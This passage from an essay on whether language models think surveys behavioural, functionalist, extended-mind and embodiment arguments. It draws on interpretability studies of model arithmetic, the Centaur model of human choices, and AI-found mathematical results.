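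Critics are more likely to object to the starting point, since they dispute that AI "understands the question". Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and estimate the success rate at well above 99 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks that refrigerators have beliefs or that their neighbours don't. ELIZA misled people only briefly, whereas many people have had long conversations with current models and still find that the models answer them.

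Cappelen and Dever insist that their argument is about evidence for mental states, not about what mental states are, though some readers took it for functionalism. If you find Jones standing over a corpse holding a knife, you have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they treat behaving like a thinker as evidence of thinking but accept that something could behave that way without thinking, so the Chinese Room and Block's machine don't refute them. They also leave consciousness out, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing. Researchers study belief and planning in animals without first deciding which animals are conscious, and Cappelen and Dever propose to do the same with LLMs.

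Their discussion of the body is one of several replies to critics who say that ChatGPT lacks something essential. They ask these critics to name the missing feature and show both that a mind requires it and that LLMs lack it. They take the embodiment objection to be that ChatGPT doesn't share our world, which might mean that it can't update its beliefs on evidence from the world or that it has no causal connection to the world. Neither kind of contact obviously requires a body. An agent that changes its code after a failed test is responding to evidence, and the people who wrote its training text interacted with the things they described.

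Cappelen and Dever also grant that LLMs are presumably never hungry, but they consider this a shallow difference. A person with a medical condition that prevented hunger would still be a person. An embodiment theorist can answer that this person still needs food, and that the theories that tie thinking to survival appeal to an organism's needs, whether or not it feels hunger.

Such a theorist can also argue in the opposite direction. If only a living body can have goals, an LLM has none. It then follows from the links Cappelen and Dever draw that an LLM has no intentions, performs no actions, and doesn't answer questions, even if it seems to. They mention this possibility themselves. Choosing between the two arguments depends on whether we are more certain that ChatGPT answers questions or that goals require a living body. Most people would probably choose the first, but they might only mean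 that its replies are useful, which wouldn't show that it has desires.

### Could input and output be enough?

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a stronger claim than Cappelen and Dever's. He holds that a brain's cognitive properties are certain properties of its input and output, namely the states of its sensory and motor neurons and how the motor neurons' activity depends on earlier sensory input. The wiring between them could be entirely different without changing the brain's cognitive properties. On this view, Block's machine, scaled up to control a body as a human brain does, would have a human mind. A brain in a vat would also have one, because its outputs would still depend on its inputs in the same way.

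Pelczar gives two arguments. The first is that beliefs and desires are whatever is directly responsible for the behaviour people normally take as a sign of them, and that a brain's input and output properties are what is directly responsible. The second is that natural selection favoured brains both for their ability to think and for how they made bodies respond to circumstances, so these are the same thing.

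Pelczar acknowledges that an opponent could say that thinking also involves how the brain produces its responses. But he asks for a reason to require any particular method, and rejects the reasons others have given. Some philosophers say that Block's machine is too inefficient to be intelligent. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their temperature, but still regulate it. Others object that the machine's responses all exist in advance. Pelczar imagines that before he was born, a demon wrote down every response his brain could produce. He says this wouldn't have stopped him from thinking, even if the demon then used the notes to move his brain from one state to the next. Block's supporters will still ask who worked out the responses in the notes.

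Pelczar also answers cases like the Chinese Room. He imagines a device that connects your brain to a body like the actor Jackie Chan's, so that the whole system's inputs and outputs match those of Chan's brain. He says there would then be two thinkers. The larger one would know Chinese even though you didn't, so your ignorance wouldn't be evidence about whether the larger system knows it.

Although this theory is very liberal, it gives little support to the claim that language models have minds. It attributes a mind to whatever resembles a known thinker in its inputs and outputs, and a model that receives and produces tokens differs greatly from a brain that receives signals from eyes and sends signals to muscles. Pelczar doubts that anyone can yet judge whether existing LLMs are cognitive agents, but he thinks people should take the possibility seriously.

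### Why a good performance might mislead

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems of the near future will be "decoys" at best. They proved that using samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves like a human, even if only somewhat better than chance, is intractable in general. The computing resources needed grow too fast to be feasible as the situations become more complex. They also warned that people who mistake the decoys for minds will get a distorted picture of human thinking.

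A proof about the general task covers its hardest cases, but actual human behaviour may have regularities that make it easier to learn. The proof is also about human-like cognition, so a system that fell well short of behaving like a human could still think in its own way, as a crow does.

The warning about decoys makes sense even without the proof. A wooden duck fools ducks because somebody carved it to look like one. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human approval, so a model will sound like a thinker whether or not it is one. This weakens the first premise of the argument from behaviour. People have an excellent record of telling which things have minds, but they earned it with humans, dogs and refrigerators. If they take fluency as a sign of a mind, as Macrine suggests, that record is weak evidence that they can judge a machine built to be fluent. In response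 to a similar worry, Cappelen and Dever say that readers attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that people don't look for a human body when they attribute minds, but these creatures usually talk, so readers may still be relying on fluency.

Freire and colleagues call the mistake "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They make two objections to Cappelen and Dever's contrast with ELIZA. Models can become less accurate over a long conversation, and even a model that stays consistent might only produce a more powerful version of ELIZA's effect. The second objection is better because it doesn't depend on models making mistakes. Freire and colleagues add that some psychological descriptions of AI may still be correct, and recommend judging each ability separately.

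Another way to expose a decoy is to change the task slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Critics have found similar failures in LLMs. In tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, for example, small changes in wording could lower a model's score.

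But a failure on one task doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", probably because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah, and early or smaller models did the same. We don't usually conclude from this that those people can't reason. But a good performance can also hide a lack of competence, so researchers have to try many variations of a task to find out whether a model has the ability.

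### "Just a next-token predictor"

Many people dismiss these questions by saying that an LLM only predicts the next token. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment in oil. A critic could try to show that prediction explains everything an LLM does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that LLMs understand. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed without argument that they don't understand.

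Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. By the critics' reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", since natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants. A model might develop complicated abilities because they help it predict text. For example, working out who committed the murder helps in predicting the last line of a detective story. Hussain and colleagues concede that evolution took place in a richer environment than a collection of text, which may matter. They also note that most models now get further training, so the claim that a model has only learned to predict text is often false.

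They answer "it's just a machine" by pointing to animal research, where scientists learned a great deal once they stopped reserving words such as "emotion" for humans. Their paper doesn't define cognition or argue that LLMs have it. They don't rebut the more specific criticisms, such as the claim that a system trained on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

Grzankowski and colleagues go slightly further. They find that mental states aren't ruled out by the argument that a model's causal history explains its behaviour without them. They conclude that people may attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to LLMs where those words imply nothing very demanding about inner life, but should be much more cautious about attributing conscious experience.

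### Who or what solved the problem?

Conversation is a poor test because it depends on the impression a system makes. A mathematical proof is a better one because its correctness doesn't depend on what anyone feels about its author. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm with no human input.

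A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition is satisfied if at least one of three statements holds, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to check. Better methods had cut the running time to roughly 1.307^n, which still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the running time of every method must grow exponentially, a conjecture now known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm refutes it, because its running time is 2 raised to a power that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows.

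Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI announced its own refutation on the same day, and that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. No computer could ever run a problem of that size, so the algorithm is useless in practice, and the model can't have found it by trying out programs and keeping the fastest. Showing that it would eventually beat brute force required an argument. The models then wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and other instances of the same models reviewed it, according to a passage from Anthropic's paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

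Someone who denies that this involved cognition has to say what else produced the algorithm. It can't have been a stored answer, because nobody had thought of the algorithm before. In Block's machine, by contrast, a programmer had always thought of the pun first, and Jones had two grandmasters to copy.

The generations of mathematicians whose work the model learned from certainly deserve some of the credit, and the critic could give them all of it. But human mathematicians learn from the same books, and we don't say that their teachers proved their theorems. Block himself says that if engineers built a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents.

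A better answer is that the model searched without thinking. Evolution produced wings and eyes the same way, by varying what already existed and keeping what worked. Anthropic's description of another result partly fits this answer. An employee who wasn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the zeta function, and left the mathematical choices to it. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, ran thousands of numerical checks, and found a new bound concerning the function.

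Mathematicians also try things and discard the failures, but it matters how the candidates arise. Blind search would not get far, since the number of possible proofs grows with their length, just as the number of conversations did for Block's machine. The model must have had some way of favouring promising ideas, and choosing them using what one knows about a problem is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. After Claude solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for weeks, Knuth praised an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026). A critic who accepts "automatic" but resists "creative" would need to explain the difference without relying on who or what did the work.

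The critic can also agree that the model reasoned, in the sense that it worked from the information it had to a correct conclusion, but say that cognition requires something more, such as a living body. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, would ask this critic to say in advance what evidence would change their mind, and to choose a standard that would also apply to a human or an animal. He objects to verdicts that depend only on what a system is, regardless of what it does. This is too strict as a general rule, since we can rightly say that a robot isn't a dog however it behaves. But being a dog depends on ancestry, and reasoning doesn't seem to. Gilestro is also right that the critic should explain why the extra condition is a requirement for intelligence rather than for consciousness or moral status.

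A critic who can't meet that demand still doesn't have to accept everything Cappelen and Dever claim. If a model finds a new algorithm, that is strong evidence that it reasoned, fairly good evidence that it planned, and much weaker evidence that it wanted to find the algorithm.

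## Whether working like a thinker is enough

Block's machine gives a reason to look at how a system produces its behaviour, not only at the behaviour. If an AI system's inner states cause one another and its answers in the same pattern as a person's do, its processing might be cognitive for the same reason the person's is. But whether two patterns count as the same depends on how closely they have to match.

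The theory behind this argument is functionalism, which identifies mental states by their causal roles. Hilary Putnam gave it its classic statement in 1967. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) explains that a state's role consists of its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Suppose Jones is crouching in a river and shaking mud through a sieve. We explain this by saying that he believes there is gold in the river and wants to find it. Something he saw or read caused the belief, the belief and the desire together led him into the water, and a month of finding only mud would probably weaken the belief. For a functionalist, whatever state in Jones has this causal role is the belief.

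If a belief is defined only by the job it does, a Martian or a robot without neurons could have the same belief as a person. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can realise the same mental state. Adams and Aizawa accept it in principle but conjecture that only neurons in fact produce cognition, because they expect processes as distinctive as cognitive ones to have equally distinctive processes underneath. Wheeler replies that vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the enzymes have different structures and use different chemical reactions.

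The example refutes the general principle, though it doesn't show that anything without neurons thinks. It also raises a difficulty for functionalists, because whether the two enzymes do the same job depends on how the job is described. Both break down alcohol, but they do so through different reactions.

### How closely must two systems match?

Philosophers call the level of detail in such a description its grain. For example, a person, a pocket calculator, and a language model that answers without writing out its steps can all add 36 and 59.

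| Grain | Person | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: the result | Gives the sum | Gives the sum | Gives the sum |
| Middle: the steps | Adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, adds the tens | Adds digit by digit and carries, in an electronic code | Combines inner patterns that stand for numbers or digits, several at once |
| Fine: timing, slips and materials | Slows down for a carry and sometimes forgets it; uses neurons | Takes a tiny fraction of a second and hardly ever slips; uses transistors | Does as much computing for an easy sum as for a hard one; uses long lists of numbers |

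The entry for the language model's steps comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Numbers increase along the length of the spring, and their position around the coil repeats at regular intervals, as the hours do on a clock. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions, much as we work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a dial with ten hours, six and nine make five, which is the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, and they checked their account by altering the models' inner states.

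At the middle grain, the calculator resembles the person more than the language model does, but few people would conclude that the calculator is the better candidate for cognition. People also differ from one another at this grain. One person rounds 59 up to 60 and takes off 1 at the end, and another counts on their fingers. Both are adding, so adding doesn't require carrying the 1.

The coarse description has the opposite fault. A kitchen scale with two bags of flour on it also gives the sum of two numbers. In 1978 Block named the two faults liberalism and chauvinism. A theory is too liberal if it attributes minds to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them because they are unlike us. Block thought that even a detailed match might not prevent liberalism. He imagined the population of China linked by radio, each person doing the job of one small part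 of a mind and all of them together controlling an artificial body. He doubted that this system would have any mental states, especially felt ones.

Functionalists disagree about where to get the right description. Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* distinguishes those who take it from everyday ideas about the mind from those who take it from the best scientific theories. Everyday ideas give a fairly coarse description, because people can explain what Jones is doing in the river without knowing anything about his brain. Scientific theories can be much more detailed, but so far most of the detail is about humans.

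### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers relied on a coarse-grained comparison when they argued that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Under their parity principle, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it does something we would readily call part of that process were it done in the head. They compare Otto with Inga, who remembers in the ordinary way that the museum is on 53rd Street. To get there, Inga consults her memory and Otto consults his notebook. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, so they say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

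They didn't want this to apply to every book Otto might read, so Clark added three conditions: Otto must have the notebook reliably available and typically use it, trust its contents more or less automatically, and be able to get at the information easily.

Critics object by citing the quirks of human memory. People recall the last items on a list better than those in the middle. Rupert adds that people remember pairs of words better when they make up their own connection between them, an advantage that would disappear if an experimenter wrote the connections into the notebook. Clark answers by imagining a Martian who lacks these quirks but is otherwise just like us. He thinks it would be absurd to say the Martian remembers nothing, so he concludes that the quirks can't be essential to memory.

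Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, describes the parity principle as a demand for equal treatment, which still needs a standard for what counts as cognitive. Under Clark's test, which he calls a "veil of metabolic ignorance", we judge a process without knowing whether it is biological, using our rough sense of what belongs to thinking and what belongs to, say, digestion. Wheeler would prefer a scientific theory of the cognitive that doesn't mention location. Clark suspects that the mechanisms of thought are too varied for any such theory. Wheeler replies that the known mechanisms still have a family resemblance, since most of them either compute or represent something.

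### Sprevak's argument from Martians

In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak turned Clark's method against functionalism itself. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. A Martian could have a mind even if its insides worked very differently from ours.
2. To allow for this, functionalists have to describe mental states coarsely, leaving out the peculiarities of human memory.
3. A Martian might store pictures of written pages in its head and look information up in them. On a coarse description, it has beliefs about what the pages say.
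4. Otto's notebook does the same job outside his head. A functional description doesn't say where the job has to happen, so the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs.
5. Clark's three conditions can't keep other objects out. A Martian could have memories that it seldom used, that it briefly checked before trusting, or that it found hard to reach, and they would still be memories.
6. Without those conditions, a great many books and other records would hold beliefs of people who could consult them.
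7. That is absurd, so functionalism is wrong.

Clark would stop after the fourth step, but the fifth uses the same kind of example he uses against his critics. Someone could accept the sixth step and say that minds are spread that widely. Sprevak takes the result as a sign that our intuitions about minds may not fit into any system.

Nicholas Shea challenges the second step in *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*. He separates what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a belief. Human beliefs might be states that connect in certain ways with human consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians would lack beliefs in that sense, but could have their own family of interconnected psychological states. The entries in Otto's notebook may not connect with his other states in the right way to be human beliefs, and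 they don't connect with any Martian states. Functionalists can therefore describe belief in fine detail without denying that Martians have minds.

Wadham attacks the way both Clark and Sprevak use their Martians. Suppose I claim that my drumstick is a pen. If you object that it can't write, I can answer that a pen without ink can't either. If you object that it doesn't look like a pen, I can describe a strangely shaped pen. I can answer every objection this way, but the drumstick still isn't a pen, because it lacks too many of a pen's features at once. Similarly, each Martian lacks one typical feature of memory and has all the others, while Otto's notebook lacks many. Some combination of these features can be essential to memory even if no single feature is.

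If Clark accepts this for his own three conditions, he can block Sprevak's fifth step, since the conditions may matter in combination. But then his critics can reply that the features that separate Otto from Inga may also matter in combination. Wadham leaves open whether Otto has the belief, and concludes only that the Martian example doesn't settle the question.

### What the Martians imply for AI

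A language model is a little like one of these Martians. Anyone who accepts that a differently built Martian could think can't deny that AI thinks just because it isn't made of living tissue or doesn't work exactly as we do. A particular AI system may still lack cognition, because its states have to do the right job. A functionalist may think that a belief's job includes working together with desires, and that the system has none.

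Defenders of extended cognition are in a more awkward position than defenders of embodied cognition. They ask us to judge Otto's notebook without considering what it is made of. By the same standard, it shouldn't matter whether a process that plans a journey or finds a mistake in a proof runs in a skull or in a data centre. They can reply that the notebook counts only as part of Otto, who is a living person, and that a language model on its own is like a notebook without an owner. This is fair, because the parity principle is about parts of a thinker. But an AI agent also does some of what Otto does, such as writing notes, consulting them, acting on them and correcting them.

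So the defender has to say what else Otto contributes, and can't answer that he is alive, because the veil hides that. Clark has suggested that the varied mechanisms of the mind may have nothing in common except their part in conscious reflection and choice. If so, an AI system without consciousness might not count as a thinker. The reason would then be its lack of consciousness rather than its lack of a body.

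A defender of embodied cognition has an easier time, because that view does not require a coarse-grained description of cognition. Wheeler explains that someone who holds that cognition is embodied but not extended can treat the movements of a hand as part of thinking while treating the pen and paper as tools. The theorist can include the body in the requirements for cognition, so that a system without limbs does not meet them. This risks chauvinism, since a Martian with a very different body might not meet them either.

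Shea's reply allows that a language model, like the Martians, might have psychological states of its own without having beliefs in the human sense. This is close to the difference claim. But his distinction doesn't settle what a family of states needs to count as psychological at all, which is the disputed question for AI.

Wadham's reply is more of a problem for AI's defenders, who often argue about one feature at a time. Cappelen and Dever's example of a person who never gets hungry shows only that hunger isn't essential by itself. A critic can still claim that a system without hunger, lasting memories, senses and a life to protect lacks too much at once. But the critic should then explain why these features matter to reasoning, since a person also differs from a calculator in many ways that have nothing to do with adding.

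### Do models only look things up?

We can't tell from these arguments how any actual model works. Language models might be look-up tables of a sort. Block's machine was impossibly large, but a model could still store many patterns from its training text and fetch whichever ones fit. Alternatively, it might build internal representations of things and work with those, as people seem to do when they plan or reason. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that models do this at least some of the time.

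Much depends on what counts as a stand-in, or representation, because engineers sometimes use the word for almost anything between a network's input and its output. Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an inner state R to represent a feature z:

- R carries information about z. This means that learning R reduces uncertainty about z. If H(z) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(z|R) is what remains, the information is H(z) − H(z|R).
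- The system can use that information. A person who only uses a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk isn't using what it tells them about Toronto.
- Using it enables behaviour towards z that is robust, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't upset it.
- R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A look-up table can't deal with cases that aren't in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, doesn't include 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for cases in which models succeed outside their training examples. In one, the makers of the Othello network trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on ordinary games. That version chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for the version with the full training.

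In another experiment, researchers gave a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, so that each code had a new name but the colours kept their relations to one another. The model scored 36 per cent, though it could hardly have seen these pairs before. When the researchers shuffled the names at random, it scored 13 per cent. The model seems to have used the structure of the colour space, not just remembered pairs.

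Yetman argues that a model that retrieves things approximately is still working with representations. For example, a translation program that has an entry for "kitten" but not "kitty" could match the words by the letters they share and give the same French word for both. To do this, it would have to compare the new word with stored representations of features.

Yetman concludes that models and people are alike at a middle level of detail, since both work partly by using representations. This likeness is modest, because the metal strip in a thermostat seems to meet Yetman's conditions too. It carries information about the temperature and is part of the mechanism that keeps a room warm in all kinds of weather. What a system does with its representations must also matter, and Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations amount to thoughts or beliefs.

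Goldstein and Levinstein take up that further question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They check language models against five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and find good evidence for all five. To have beliefs and desires, a model would also need stable dispositions to act, so that its outputs make most sense as attempts to reach goals. They find the evidence for this, which comes mainly from games, suggestive but not decisive. A functionalist about belief could therefore say that models have the representations that belief requires but may or may not have the dispositions.

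Behaviour alone can't show whether a system uses representations. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school on the way home and has never driven there from work. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, or she may have turned right at every corner and reached the school by luck, and you would have to look in the car to find out which.

Probes let researchers examine a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes of the Othello network got the contents of a square wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But probes can mislead. Levinstein and a colleague trained several to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of a Llama model. The probes did well on the original statements, but some did worse than guessing on the negations of those statements. They had probably learned to detect something that merely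 correlated with truth in the original examples.

### Reasoning, planning and arithmetic inside a model

Researchers can also trace how one state leads to the next. In 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method it calls a microscope for AI. The method identifies features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable concept, and traces how they influence one another. Anthropic built it partly because a model's written reasoning may not describe the steps that produced its answer.

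The Decoder reports that when researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Dallas being in Texas and then linked these to Austin being the capital of Texas. A person would also go through Texas, although Claude could in principle have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The researchers also found that Claude plans several words ahead when it writes poetry, even though it produces only one token at a time.

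To test such accounts, researchers change a feature and see whether the answer changes to match. In one case they replaced the feature for opposites with the one for synonyms. According to a reader's review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, this worked in several languages, and the replacement needed about four times its usual strength each time. The model seems to handle opposites the same way in all of these languages. This is another likeness at the middle grain, where one step leads to another through a shared idea. The evidence comes from a few examples, and *Language model mysteries revealed* notes that the methods capture only part of what happens inside a model.

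Claude does arithmetic in a less human way, working on a sum along several paths at once. The review describes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. It compares such features to a memorised multiplication table. This feature alone can't give the answer to 36 + 59, because 45 and 85 also end in 5, so other features have to supply the rest of the answer.

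So a single sum can involve both remembering and calculating. People do both too, since almost everyone who carries a 1 simply remembers that six and nine make fifteen. But most people finish the units before starting on the tens, while the model works on different aspects of the answer in parallel.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found something closer to the school method, with separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. A circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job. The researchers transplanted activity from one sum into another, for example replacing the units circuit's activity in 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity from 347 + 415 = 762. The answer should become 572 if the circuit handles only its own digit, or 582 if it also passes on a carry. They report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms as sums without, and that addition and subtraction use largely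 different circuits.

These studies don't all describe the same method, so we can't assume that language models have a single way of adding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the general lesson is about organisation. It describes a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B in which several parallel computations jointly determine the answer, though none does so alone. Because the procedure is general, it can be expected to work for sums the model has never met. The paper takes this kind of organisation to be what we mean when we say that a model understands something. By that standard, a model can understand addition without adding as people do. But a pocket calculator's circuits are also general and reliable, so it would seem to meet the standard too. Perhaps a calculator does understand addition, but I suspect most people would conclude that understanding requires something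 more.

### A model trained on ten million human choices

Unlike these models, Centaur was meant to imitate human psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model. They collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained the model to predict what each person chose. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of their number.

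Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and tested Centaur on them. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the untrained Llama 0.58, and models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments 0.56. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did, and the psychologists' models about 57 per cent. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

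Centaur also did well on some experiments it had not seen. In the two-step task, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to one of two planets, and then look for treasure there. Centaur had trained on the spaceship version, and it still predicted people's choices better than competing models when the story was about magic carpets. It also beat the untrained Llama on logic problems, which its training had not included. Its inner states also became better at predicting brain scans of people doing the two-step task, although nobody had trained it to predict brain scans.

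Only the brain scans concern anything inside a person. The rest of the evidence shows that Centaur's choices resemble the buttons people press. The scans show that some information in Centaur's states correlates with brain activity, but not that Centaur and the brain process that information in the same way.

Critics doubt that even this likeness is very deep. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. In their example, one of two slot machines pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after fifty turns they swap. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right about most of a player's choices. But if the program played by itself, it would keep repeating its own last choice, so it would stay with the wrong machine for ever.

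Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The untrained Llama was worse at prediction but adapted more naturally. In a card-sorting test it hadn't been trained on, Centaur was also much more likely than people to stick to a rule that had stopped working.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone, with better results. In a task about when to explore and when to play safe, it averaged 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78. The task was designed to measure a human habit of exploring more when more turns are left. Namazova and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that Centaur didn't have this habit. Both findings could be right, because a player can score about as well as people do without it.

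In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. With only the list of past choices left, it outperformed them on two. It did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of the task information, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns instead of understanding the instructions. Xie and Zhu reach a similar view in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, where they find that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the way people's choices depend on their earlier ones.

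The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. Centaur had to predict what a participant would do, and the text still included the participant's earlier choices. Anybody who read "always choose J" and then saw the participant choosing other letters would stop expecting J, so Centaur's predictions were sensible. The evidence from when Centaur played on its own is stronger, because it then had no human choices to follow.

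Centaur also differs from people in finer details. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found them very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics pointed to the number of digits it could recall and its superhuman reaction times. These differences are a serious fault in a model of human memory, but they are no more reason to deny that Centaur has a memory than to deny that Clark's Martian has one.

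Much of the criticism concerns whether Centaur explains human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever brought them treasure, and others work out which spaceship is likely to take them to the right planet. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces this mixture, mistakes included, but has no explicit mechanism for working out where a spaceship will go. Centaur could still have learned one, since researchers have found a helix in models that add, even though nobody built it into them.

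Yetman distinguishes whether a system is a good model of human cognition from whether it has cognition itself. A calculator is a poor model of how people add, but it gives the right sum. Similarly, Centaur could be a poor model of how people choose and still make choices in its own way. Its success at predicting people doesn't show that it thinks, since a good enough table of statistics might predict them too.

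### The same score by different means

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked directly for cases in which AI gets humanlike results through a different process from the one humans use. They gave 30 short tasks, most of them from psychology laboratories, to people and to three AI agents, which used the same web pages through screenshots. The agents ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 2025 models. The researchers kept the results of 97 people and 150 agent runs.

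On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. For these tasks, the researchers trained a program to tell people from agents. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program reached 0.55 using only the scores and 0.88 using details of how each participant did the task, such as whether they repeated a choice that had just earned a reward or how they moved around a grid of pictures.

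The researchers call these details measures of process, but they are still behaviour, described more finely, and don't show which mechanism produced it. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since a person sees a continuous scene and moves a mouse, while the agent gets a still picture and returns a command. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in the result. Even so, the difference is large, and it is what one would expect if people and agents resemble each other only at a coarse grain.

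A critic of AI could take these habits as a sign of a missing body. Rmus and colleagues also tested how far training could change them. On three tasks that they could put into text, they measured the average gap between each model and people, in units of the variation among participants. The gap was between 1.07 and 1.65 for the three agents and 0.44 for Centaur. Training other models on human choices in those three tasks brought the gap to 0.40, and training them directly on the human habits brought it to 0.22.

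None of these models had a body, so training on text can produce quite a lot of human habit without one. But the habits didn't carry over well. When the specially trained models were tested on tasks outside their training, the gap rose to more than 0.6 with either method. People don't need separate training to be forgetful in one task and hasty in another. An embodiment theorist would say this is because they bring the same eyes, hands and nervous system to all of them.

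## What embodiment theories claim about the body

An embodiment theorist who traces people's habits to their eyes, hands and nervous system could mean several things. The body might only influence how someone thinks, as having a piano at home influences which tunes a child learns, or it might be part of the thinking itself. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro distinguishes three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* uses to organise the field:

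- *Conceptualization*: an organism's body limits which concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently.
- *Replacement*: scientists should stop explaining cognition in terms of computation, symbols and inner representations, and look instead at how brain, body and surroundings interact.
- *Constitution*: the body, and perhaps part of the world, belongs to the cognitive process and doesn't merely cause it.

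Theorists often hold more than one of these claims, but the claims have different consequences for AI.

### Concepts that start from the body

The best-known argument for conceptualization comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson. People learn unfamiliar concepts through metaphors. A child who knows about foot races can learn about elections by hearing that the candidates are running and that one of them started too fast. But the metaphors have to begin with concepts learned in some other way, and Lakoff and Johnson think that these come from moving a human body around. We have the concept *up* because we stand upright and almost every movement changes or maintains our posture. We then use it to think about happiness, as when we say that someone's spirits rise. They say that stationary spheres that floated in a fluid and perceived equally well in all directions would have no concepts of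 front and back.

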